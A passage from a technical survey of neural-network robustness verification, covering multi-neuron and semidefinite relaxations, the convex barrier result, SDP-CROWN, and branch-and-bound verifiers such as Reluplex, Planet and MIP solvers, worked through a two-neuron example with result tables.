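where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For an unstable neuron, these inequalities describe the hull exactly when combined with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the input ranges. For the first neuron in the example, I = {x2} gives ℓ(I) = 1 − 1 = 0, and adding x1 lowers ℓ to −2. The formula then gives y1 ≤ x2 + 1.

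The number of inequalities can grow exponentially. A neuron with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 of them, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10^30. A verifier can manage without listing them because a fast separation procedure finds the one that a proposed solution violates most:

1. For each input, compute the fraction (x_i − lo_i)/(hi_i − lo_i).
2. Add the inputs to I in increasing order of this fraction.
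3. Stop at the first input that would make ℓ negative, and use it as h.

Sorting n inputs takes about n·log n steps, and a refinement reduces this to linear time. In the two-neuron example, the triangle LP's false solution has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y1 = y2 = 1.5. For the first neuron, the fractions are 1 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, so x2 enters I and x1 becomes h. The resulting inequality is y1 ≤ 1 + x2, which excludes the false solution because it limits y1 to 1 when x2 = 0. For the second neuron, the procedure gives y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Solving the LP again with both inequalities gives S ≤ 2.

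An inequality that excludes a false solution in this way is called a cutting plane. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers that use this procedure. For each bound, OptC2V adds cutting planes to the LP in up to three rounds. FastC2V avoids LPs. It runs a backward pass, replaces the upper lines of neurons whose values violate one of the new inequalities, and runs the pass again. The table shows how many images each method proved robust, out of those correctly classified among the first 1,000 test images, with average seconds per image in brackets.

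| Method | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 259 (5.6) | 162 (0.9) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | 392 (57) | 274 (5.3) | 691 (16) | 390 (15) |
| Triangle LP | 307 (2,825) | 242 (23) | 743 (25) | 373 (38) |
| OptC2V | 528 (3,451) | 436 (55) | 771 (102) | 398 (105) |
| kPoly, from its own paper | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
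| Attack found no counterexample | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle LP did on three of these four networks. On the first network, it took about a minute per image, while the LP took 47 minutes. Using one well-chosen upper bound per neuron can therefore prove more images robust than solving the triangle LP exactly. But even OptC2V left 383 images undecided on the first network.

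OptC2V and kPoly each perform better on some networks, and in theory neither relaxation is always tighter. In the two-neuron example, the joint inequality gives S − x1 an upper bound of 1, which is exact. The inequalities for separate neurons allow y1 = y2 = 1 at the origin, so their upper bound is 2, the same as the triangle LP's.

The order reverses for the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1], written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) note in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that k-ReLU then reduces to the triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of 3/2. Taking the hull over both inputs gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 and therefore the exact bound of 1. This is consistent with the theorem of Baader and colleagues that no single-neuron relaxation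 is exact for this function, because the theorem covers only relaxations that relate y to z alone.

In deeper layers, the inputs x_i are outputs of earlier neurons and depend on one another. The hull still lets them vary independently within a box, so some geometric loss remains.

### Dual solvers for exponentially many constraints

The LPs behind OptC2V are slow on large networks. De Palma and colleagues developed dual solvers that run on GPUs. They start from an earlier mixed-integer formulation by Anderson and colleagues, which describes the same hull with the on/off variable δ. It has one constraint for every subset I of a neuron's inputs:

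y ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i·(x_i − lo_i·(1 − δ)) + δ·(b + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·hi_i).

When I is empty, this becomes y ≤ u·δ, where u is the neuron's upper bound from interval arithmetic. Without tighter pre-activation bounds, which a backward pass often gives, this formulation can be looser than the triangle LP, so De Palma and colleagues add those bounds explicitly.

The dual has a multiplier for each constraint, and therefore exponentially many. But by weak duality, a solver can leave most of them at 0 and still get a valid bound. In the two-neuron example, two multipliers are enough. Setting them to 1 for y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 turns the objective into

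2.6 − y1 − y2 + (y1 − 1 − x2) + (y2 − 1 + x2) = 0.6,

which is the true minimum margin.

The first solver, Active Set, starts with the multipliers of the triangle LP and improves them by gradient steps. Periodically, it runs a separation procedure and adds a multiplier for the most violated constraint in each layer. As the set of multipliers grows, the bounds improve but memory use increases. The second solver, Saddle Point, needs memory only in proportion to the size of the network, but it restricts the range of the multipliers, which can loosen the bound. De Palma and colleagues report that both solvers reach better bounds than general-purpose solvers in about a tenth of the time.

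### Why even the best layerwise relaxation is incomplete

More computing power allows larger groups, but Mao and colleagues prove that error can remain even when a group covers a whole layer. They study the tightest possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the joint convex hull of all the neurons in a layer over the set that the earlier layers' constraints allow. This relaxation is exact for the two-neuron example, which has one hidden layer, but it can be inexact when a second layer of ReLUs follows.

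Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer that computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If both u1 and u2 are positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − (u1 + u2) ≥ 1. If either is 0, its term is already 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

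The input (−1, −1) produces (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input can produce. At (1, 1), f is 0, so the lower bound falls from 1 to 0. The second layer's constraints cannot exclude (1, 1), because they relate that layer's outputs only to u1 and u2 and must hold for every pair in the convex set.

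Multiplying the output weights by a large enough number can make the error arbitrarily large. This also widens the true range of outputs, so Mao and colleagues give a separate construction in which the computed range can be any number of times wider than the true one.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the limit either. Suppose a verifier takes the exact convex hull of every r consecutive layers. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of a network like the one above with at least r layers that copy their inputs unchanged. No constraint spans both halves, so the relaxation again includes the unreachable point. The same argument works if r is any fixed fraction of the network's depth below 1, even 99%. The relaxation is exact for every network only if it takes the hull of all the layers at once, which is no easier than the original problem.

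Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to the sigmoid and tanh. It is a worst-case result, meaning that every such relaxation fails on some network. A verifier that deleted redundant copying layers could avoid this particular construction. The theorem also gives no estimate of the error on trained networks.

### Rewriting the network or dividing the input

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to recover exact bounds. One is to add neurons that clip each output to its true range. If an output f has minimum m and maximum n over the input set, the new network computes

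m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − n).

This equals f for every real input. The joint hull of the two new ReLUs keeps their difference between 0 and n − m, so the computed bounds are exactly m and n. In the example above, f ranges over [1, 2], and clipping restores the lower bound of 1. Clipping adds only two ReLUs per output, but building them requires m and n, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues therefore present this as a result about which functions networks can express, not as an algorithm.

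They also present it as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but that claim is too strong for a single input set. Even IBP gives exact bounds if f is clipped in two steps, as m + ReLU(n − m − ReLU(n − f)). The inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one lies between 0 and n − m.

The maximum function provides better evidence of an advantage. Mao and colleagues compute the maximum of d inputs in [0, 1] with a network that compares them one after another. A relaxation that takes the hull of just one ReLU's output with all the inputs to its layer is exact for this network, with no clipping and no prior knowledge of the answer.

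The other remedy is to divide the input set into convex parts. The layerwise relaxation is exact on a part if the part's image stays a convex polytope after every layer, since taking the convex hull then adds no unreachable points. A finite number of parts is always enough, because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions. Computing only the correct lower bound may take fewer parts. In the example with the point (1, 1), three are enough: the inputs where u2 = 0, those where u1 = 0 and u2 > 0, and those where both are positive. Even the triangle LP gives the correct lower bound of 1 on each part.

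For the maximum of d inputs, the best layerwise relaxation needs only one part. Branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) parts to guarantee exact bounds, or 1,024 for 11 inputs. Mao and colleagues prove that the layerwise relaxation never needs more parts than a single-neuron relaxation that keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. A robustness proof can often stop earlier because it only needs a positive margin. The number of parts also doesn't reflect the time spent on each one, and computing a full layer's hull, or checking that an image is convex, can be very slow. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm for dividing the input this way to future work.

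## When are semidefinite relaxations tighter than linear ones?

A linear relaxation connects two neurons only if the verifier finds an inequality that involves both, such as y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. A semidefinite relaxation includes the products of neuron values, which relate every neuron to every other. It proves the property in the two-neuron example without searching for extra constraints. On some other networks it is looser than the triangle LP, and it usually takes far more computation.

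### From ReLU to a matrix of products

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, construct the relaxation in four steps:

1. Write y = ReLU(z) as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. The last equation makes y equal to 0 or z, and the two inequalities select the larger.
2. Write each range l ≤ x ≤ u as (x − l)·(x − u) ≤ 0, which is the same as x² ≤ (l + u)·x − l·u.
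3. Put the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs into one vector v, and form the matrix P = v·vᵀ, whose entries are all the products of two entries of v. Replace each product in the constraints with the matching entry of P. Every constraint is now linear in P.
4. A matrix of the form v·vᵀ has rank one, which is not a convex condition. Drop it, and require only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w.

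A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix under linear constraints. It is a convex problem that general solvers handle in polynomial time.

The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its top left corner are always averages of products over a single weighted collection of points. Step 4 therefore replaces a single run of the network with a collection of points, and the constraints have to hold only on average. The averages still carry information about how neurons vary together, because one collection has to produce all of them.

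### The bound for the two-neuron example

Write avg(q) for the average of a quantity q over the points. For one neuron, the equation avg(y²) = avg(y·z) can be rearranged to

avg((y − z/2)²) = avg(z²)/4.

An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so

avg(y) ≤ avg(z)/2 + √avg(z²)/2.

In the two-neuron example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Adding the inequalities for the two neurons gives

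avg(S) ≤ avg(x1) + (√avg(z1²) + √avg(z2²))/2.

The two square roots can't both be large. Since z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2², and the average of each squared input is at most 1, avg(z1²) and avg(z2²) add up to at most 4. The sum of their roots is largest when both are 2, which gives 2√2. Therefore

S ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414,

and the margin is at least 0.18, which proves the property.

This bound lies between the LP's 3 and the exact 2 because of the regions the two relaxations use. The LP's upper lines must hold over the whole square of pairs (z1, z2), while the SDP uses z1² + z2² ≤ 4, a disc of radius 2. The disc fits inside the square and contains the diamond of possible pairs, whose four corners lie on the disc's edge.

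The solution that reaches 1 + √2 consists of two equally weighted points. Both have x1 = 1, while x2 is 1 at one and −1 at the other. At the first point, z1 = 2 and z2 = 0, but y1 is about 1.71 and y2 about 0.71. Neither is a correct ReLU output, because y1·(y1 − z1) is −0.5 and y2·(y2 − z2) is 0.5, when both should be 0. The two neurons swap values at the second point, so each product averages to 0 across the two points.

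### Why neither relaxation always wins

For a single ReLU whose input ranges over [l, u], the SDP's upper bound is

y ≤ (x + √((l + u)·x − l·u))/2.

This curve passes through both ends of the ReLU's graph. If l = −u, it is the same straight line as the upper side of the triangle. Otherwise it lies above that line between the two ends. For example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the SDP allows y up to 0.87 at x = 0, while the triangle allows only up to 0.75. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter.

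The SDP is tighter than the LP when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the same two neurons, then extend the comparison to a layer of m neurons with d inputs in [−1, 1] and random weights of 1 or −1. For the sum of the outputs, the LP's upper bound is at least m·d/2, while the SDP's is, with high probability, at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). If m = d, the LP's bound grows as d² and the SDP's only as d^1.5.

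They also tested trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.1. The first two networks in the table have one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third has three hidden layers. The last two columns give the share of 1,000 test images that each relaxation failed to prove robust.

| Training | Attack succeeds | SDP fails | LP fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bound for the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
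| LP dual | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The SDP did better even on the network trained for the LP. The comparison on the PGD network is weaker evidence of how well the triangle LP can perform, because both methods used interval arithmetic to bound the hidden layers. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5.

A verifier can also impose both sets of constraints. Batten and colleagues did this in 2021 by adding the upper side of the triangle to the SDP, after observing that the SDP alone was sometimes looser than the LP. With the same bounds l and u, the combination is never looser than either relaxation alone. In the two-neuron example, the added constraint doesn't change the SDP's result, because the SDP's solution has an average y1 of 1.21 and the triangle allows up to 1.5.

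### One hierarchy for SDP verifiers

Different SDP verifiers keep different constraints on the matrix. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) compares them by starting from an exact formulation.

The completely positive formulation splits each neuron's input z into nonnegative positive and negative parts, y and n = y − z, with y·n = 0. The matrix now holds the products of all these parts and of the slack variables that turn inequalities into equations. It must be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices v·vᵀ where every vector v has only nonnegative entries.

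y and n are then non-negative at every point, so their product is never negative. If the average of y·n is 0, the product must therefore be 0 at every point. The formulation also pairs each linear equation with its square. If a quantity has average b and its square has average b², the quantity doesn't vary, so the equation holds at every point. Every point is therefore a real run of the network, and the average margin can't fall below the true minimum.

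This problem is convex but still NP-hard, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Relaxing that one condition produces a hierarchy:

- Completely positive matrices give the exact answer.
- Doubly non-negative matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, give a problem that SDP solvers can handle.
- Positive semidefinite matrices without the sign condition give looser bounds.

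Between the first two levels lies a sequence of further SDPs, which become tighter and more expensive.

The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues is at the third level, with added constraints from the neurons' ranges. A 2022 verifier by Fazlyab and colleagues is between the second and third levels, because it requires products of positive parts with negative parts to be non-negative but doesn't require this of the other products.

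In the two-neuron example, the sign condition makes the bound smaller than the basic SDP's 1 + √2. In the only basic SDP solution that reaches 1 + √2, the negative parts n1 and n2 are −0.29 and 0.71 at one point and 0.71 and −0.29 at the other. The average of n1·n2 is therefore about −0.21, and a doubly non-negative matrix can't have a negative entry.

Brown and colleagues compared the relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation was usually the tightest and often exact, while the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact. Removing the sign condition from the doubly non-negative relaxation produced errors of at least 243 times the true value. The published SDPs that omit this condition did much better because they also use bounds on each neuron.

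### The cost of size and depth

Each step of a standard SDP solver takes time cubic in the matrix dimension, which grows with the number of neurons. One remedy is to solve the dual, where any allowed multipliers give a valid bound. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) presents a dual solver whose memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons. Each of its steps takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, which run efficiently on a GPU. On two networks trained without regard to verification, the solver raised the share of images proved robust to ℓ∞ perturbations from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

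Another remedy is to store the matrix as Y·Yᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the doubly non-negative relaxation, using two columns. The smaller problem isn't convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum, and a bound taken from it could be false. The method therefore needs a separate certificate that the minimum is global. On random networks with two inputs, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the two-column solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. Computing the certificate still required solving an SDP as large as the original, so the complete method does not yet scale.

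Depth can also deprive the SDP of strict feasibility, which interior-point solvers, the standard kind, rely on. An SDP is strictly feasible if some allowed matrix P satisfies wᵀPw > 0 for every non-zero w. Otherwise, the SDP and its dual can have different optimal values, and the solver can return wrong answers. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested for strict feasibility on networks with 20 neurons per layer and images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Up to eight layers, their solver finished at least 94% of the tests, but the room inside the allowed set shrank from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. At ten layers, it finished 18% on MNIST and 26% on a similar set of clothing images. At 16 layers, it finished none, even with 512-bit arithmetic.

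Ueda and colleagues propose five changes to the SDP, which together solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. They found that the usual bounds on each hidden neuron worsen strict feasibility, and they conclude that these bounds have no benefit. But Raghunathan and colleagues had found that the bounds matter for tightness, because without them their SDP failed to prove robustness for more than 90% of images. A constraint can evidently tighten the relaxation and still make it harder to solve, so the advice to drop these bounds may not apply to larger networks.

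Even when solved exactly, the SDP relaxation can be loose for deep networks. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies the related problem of finding the smallest ℓ2 distance an input must move for the network's output to lie within a radius ρ of a chosen target. For one hidden layer, the SDP gives the exact distance under certain conditions, such as when ρ is small enough relative to the target and the starting point is not too far away. For several layers, it is usually loose. The ordinary robustness problem is the limit as ρ goes to infinity, where the SDP is often loose even with one hidden layer, as in the two-neuron example.

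### SDP-CROWN and ℓ2 perturbations

The results so far on trained networks concern ℓ∞ perturbations. Linear bound propagation loses more precision on ℓ2 perturbations because it computes the lines that bound each ReLU over a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the backward pass of α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lower lines, but use an SDP to improve the constant term at each layer. Suppose the quantity to be bounded from below is c·ReLU(z), where z lies within distance ρ of a centre ẑ. For any slopes g and any λ > 0, a valid lower bound is g·z + h, with

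h = −½·(λ·(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/λ)·Σ φ_i²),

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λ·ẑ_i, g_i + λ·ẑ_i, 0).

The formula comes from the dual of a small SDP for one layer, so the verifier never has to solve an SDP numerically. It only tunes one extra number, λ, for each layer.

Suppose the centre is 0, g comes from α-CROWN, and λ takes its best value. Let q be g with its positive entries set to 0. The constant is then −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of q's entries for the box, and −ρ times the Euclidean length of q for the ball. The ball's constant is therefore up to √n times smaller in magnitude, and exactly √n times smaller when all n entries of g are equal and negative. Chiu and colleagues describe this case as a one-neuron network, but the theorem is about one layer of n neurons, and the two constants are equal when n = 1. For other centres and deeper networks, they measured the gain instead of proving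 it.

When the inputs of the two-neuron example fill the disc of radius 1, linear bound propagation gives S ≤ x1 + √2. The pairs (z1, z2) fill a disc of radius √2, so with the same slopes of 1/2, SDP-CROWN reduces the constant by a factor of √2, from √2·(1/2 + 1/2) = √2 to √2·√(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. The resulting bound, S ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, is exact.

A ball is less useful when the inputs fill a box. The smallest ball containing the box is √n times as wide as the box, which can cancel the whole gain. If each of n neurons takes a different input and the box is centred at 0, the two constants are equal even in the case that favours the ball most.

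The largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 model, had about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of full SDP verifiers at around 10,000 neurons. With an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of the images robust on this network, in an average of 73 seconds. α-CROWN proved 2.5%, and β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 5%. Based on the attack results, at most 72.5% could be robust.

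Much of this success depends on the networks, which Chiu and colleagues had retrained to have small Lipschitz constants, so that their outputs change slowly with the input. On the large network, the bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants proved 47.5% of the images robust, far more than α-CROWN did. SDP-CROWN is also much less precise than a full SDP, though much faster. On a small MNIST network, it proved 32.5% of the images robust, taking 2.5 seconds per image, while the full SDP proved 53%, taking about 18 minutes per image.

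### Keeping the tilt of an ellipsoid

Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches a ball into an ellipsoid, usually at an angle to the axes. SDP-CROWN encloses it in a new ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. To see the cost, replace the first layer of the example with

z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2,

where the inputs fill the disc of radius 1. The pairs now fill a thin ellipse along the line z1 = z2, and z1 − z2 never exceeds 0.2. The enclosing ellipse is a disc of radius √2, ten times too wide in the thin direction. It contains the pair (1, −1), where the difference is 2. The box around the true ellipse contains this pair as well, so combining the two shapes does not exclude it.

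In general, the excess width equals the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of the weight matrix, after rescaling each neuron. Training for a small Lipschitz constant limits how much this loosens the bounds, because the propagated ball stays small. The networks in the 2025 tests had estimated Lipschitz constants between about 0.8 and 5, while the ordinary and adversarially trained networks that Chiu and colleagues added in 2026 had estimates between 325 and 1,132.

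The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the true image {Wx + b} of the previous layer's ellipsoid alongside the two enclosing shapes. For an ℓ2 ball at the input, this describes the values entering the first layer exactly, but in later layers the errors from earlier enclosures remain. It also tunes the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN, which reduces functional loss as well as geometric loss.

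Keeping the image makes the dual harder. Each neuron has a multiplier λ_i, and the bound contains a penalty σ that must be at least the largest eigenvalue of

M = Wᵀ·diag(λ)·W,

where the ellipsoid's widths have been absorbed into W and the term for the enclosing ellipsoid is left out. Enforcing this exactly means handling a large, dense matrix at every step. The original SDP-CROWN used a cruder condition that multiplies the square of W's largest stretch by the largest λ_i. The new method uses scaled diagonal dominance: for any positive numbers s_i, it is enough that

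σ ≥ M_ii + Σ (s_j/s_i)·|M_ij| for every row i, where the sum runs over j ≠ i.

This needs only sums of absolute values, and the method tunes the scaling s together with the other parameters. For the thin ellipse with λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0, M has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01 and off-diagonal entries 0.1, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.01. The crude condition requires σ ≥ 2. Diagonal dominance requires σ ≥ 1.1 without scaling and σ ≥ 1.01 with s = (1, 0.1), which matches the largest eigenvalue exactly. In convolutional layers, most entries of M are 0 because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, so a GPU can compute the sums without storing the whole matrix.

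The table shows the share of images proved robust to ℓ2 perturbations on the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. "Best earlier method" is the highest result from any of the original SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN, β-CROWN, the Lipschitz product or BICCOS, which adds cutting planes to branch and bound.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Limit from attacks | Best earlier method | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
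|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

Chiu and colleagues summarise the improvements as 17% to 57.5%, and 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound, though the table shows that these are percentage points. The second range overstates what the new bounds contribute, because on four of the five networks the best earlier method was the original SDP-CROWN, which ran without branch and bound. On the Lipschitz-regularised networks, where the original ellipsoids were already fairly tight, the new bounds alone added 2 to 11.5 points.

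The new method averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image on the five networks in the table, and 7 to 49 seconds with branch and bound. It handles only ReLU networks. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1, including the ℓ∞ box, but they test only ℓ2 perturbations, so how well it works against ℓ∞ perturbations is unknown.

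## In what sense are exact verifiers all branch and bound?

None of the practical relaxations covered so far can prove every true property. An exact verifier can, by dividing the problem into cases that are easier to bound. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues showed that two of the best known early exact verifiers for ReLU networks, Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of branch and bound, a general method for finding the global minimum of a function. The early verifiers had looked unrelated because they came from automated reasoning, integer programming and interval arithmetic.

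### The algorithm

For verification, branch and bound works as follows:

1. Start a list that contains the whole problem.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and split it into parts that together cover it.
3. For each part, compute a lower bound and an upper bound on the smallest margin.
4. If an upper bound is negative, stop, because the input that produced it is a counterexample.
5. Discard each part whose lower bound is positive, and put the others on the list.
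6. If the list is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, return to step 2.

A verifier's designer has to choose a search order, a splitting rule, and methods for computing the lower and upper bounds. The lower bound usually comes from a convex relaxation, and random sampling is enough for a crude upper bound.

General branch and bound finds the minimum. It discards a part when its lower bound exceeds the best upper bound found on any part, and it stops when the smallest remaining lower bound is close to that upper bound. Verification requires only the sign of the minimum, so a verifier can use 0 in place of the best upper bound.

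Search order matters most when the property is false, since a good order reaches a counterexample sooner. To prove a true property, the verifier has to discard every part, whatever the order.

In the two-neuron example, the triangle LP gives S ≤ 3 for the whole problem, and the proof needs a bound below 2.6. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of z1:

- If z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so S = y2 ≤ 2.
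- If z1 ≥ 0, then y1 = z1 and S ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1.

Only the second part needs another split, on z2. If z2 ≤ 0, then S = z1 ≤ 2. If z2 ≥ 0, then S = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2. The search ends with three leaves (parts that need no further split), and S is at most 2 in each.

### Reluplex and Planet

Reluplex and Planet are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical combination of constraints, in this case linear ones. To verify a property, they search for a counterexample and report that the property holds if they prove that none exists.

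*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a table of equations that express some variables in terms of the others, and a pivot swaps one variable from each group. Reluplex treats a neuron's input z and output y as separate variables that may temporarily violate y = ReLU(z). It first moves any out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds, pivoting where necessary. Then it picks a neuron with y ≠ ReLU(z) and changes one of the two values to repair it. After five repairs to the same neuron, it splits on that neuron.

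The two-neuron example shows why the split is necessary. Suppose Reluplex is searching for an input with S ≥ 2.6 and has reached x1 = x2 = 1, with z1 = y1 = 2, z2 = 0 and y2 = 0.6. All the linear constraints hold, but y2 should be 0. Raising z2 to 0.6 to match y2 can move x2 to 0.4, which lowers z1 to 1.4, so y1 is now too high. Lowering y1 to 1.4 fixes that but reduces S to 2. Since no counterexample exists, the repairs could go on forever without a split.

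In branch-and-bound terms, the repairs are a search for a negative upper bound. The relaxation is y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u, which is looser than the triangle relaxation, so S can reach 4 in the example.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so there are 2^300 combinations of neuron states. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computation in total. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others.

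*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, which assigns states to neurons directly. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula, decides which neurons are on or off. Before each new decision, Planet solves an LP that uses the triangle relaxation for the undecided neurons. If the LP has no solution, Planet rules out every way of completing the current assignment.

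Planet reports a counterexample only once it has fixed the state of every neuron. This is a serious weakness on false properties, none of which Planet settled in the ACAS Xu tests by Bunel and colleagues.

### The LP inside a mixed-integer program

The mixed-integer program (MIP) for a ReLU network has an on/off variable δ for each unstable neuron. It is called the "big-M" encoding, after the large constants in the limits y ≤ u·δ and y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ). A MIP solver first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1. This reduces the encoding to the triangle relaxation, so the solver starts from the same LP as Planet. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) mention this link in a footnote of *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and Bunel and colleagues derive it in an appendix.

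The solver's splits also match ReLU splits. In the two-neuron example, the LP's false solution at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 has δ = 3/4 for both neurons. Since δ must be 0 or 1, the solver branches on one of the two variables. Setting δ to 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, while setting it to 1 forces y = z ≥ 0. These are the two cases of a ReLU split, and they lead to the same three leaves.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents exact encodings as an older approach that branch and bound improved on. But MIP solvers also use branch and bound, so the contrast is between general-purpose solvers and specialised ones.

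The constants in the encoding affect how much branching is needed. Some early verifiers replaced both −l and u with the larger of the two, M, which loosens the relaxation's upper bound on y to (z + M)/2. For l = −1 and u = 3, this bound is 1.5 at z = 0, compared with 0.75 for the triangle relaxation.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of tight bounds on a convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.1. Their verifier, MIPVerify, took 3.5 seconds per image and spent nearly all of that time computing l and u. The search then visited 1.9 nodes on average, with a median of zero. When they computed l and u over all valid images instead of the small ball, the search visited 650 nodes on average and the time rose to 58 seconds. The first search was probably easy partly because the network had been trained with Wong and Kolter's LP dual, which tends to make the triangle relaxation nearly exact.

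MIPVerify computes interval bounds first and solves LPs only for neurons whose sign those bounds do not determine. Without this shortcut, MIPVerify took 7.8 seconds per image.

Large constants can also cause numerical errors. Bunel and colleagues found that MIP solvers sometimes returned false counterexamples when used only to check whether a margin of 0 or less was possible. They avoided the problem on their test set by making the solver minimise the margin and stop at the first negative value.

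### What the common description led to

Because the methods all fit the branch-and-bound scheme, Bunel and colleagues could swap parts between them. The table compares three existing approaches with BaBSB, the best verifier they built this way.

| Verifier | Search order | Split | Lower bound | Search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | No priority | A ReLU that needed repeated repairs | Relaxation with y ≤ u | Repairs to broken ReLUs |
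| Planet | No priority | A neuron chosen by the SAT solver | Triangle LP | None before all neurons are fixed |
| MIP solver | Solver's own rule | A variable δ | LP with relaxed δ | Solver's own methods |
| BaBSB | Lowest bound first | An input, chosen by quick trial bounds | Triangle LP with l and u recomputed for each part | Random inputs |

Reluplex solved 79.3% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within two hours each, and BaBSB solved 98.4% within one hour each. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate almost 100 times faster. This was a large advance for 2017, but part of it may come from software, because Reluplex used the open-source LP solver GLPK and BaBSB used Gurobi, which is potentially faster.

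BaBSB took 1.8 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer subproblems, partly because it recomputed the bounds l and u after every split. A variant with Planet's splits and relaxation also did much better than Planet once it recomputed these bounds. BaBSB also chose its splits differently. It tried splitting each input and compared the results using Wong and Kolter's fast bound, instead of always halving the widest range, which reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold.

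### Splitting the inputs

BaBSB divides the input box, so its subproblems are smaller boxes. For the two-neuron example, halving the range of x1 gives the following bounds:

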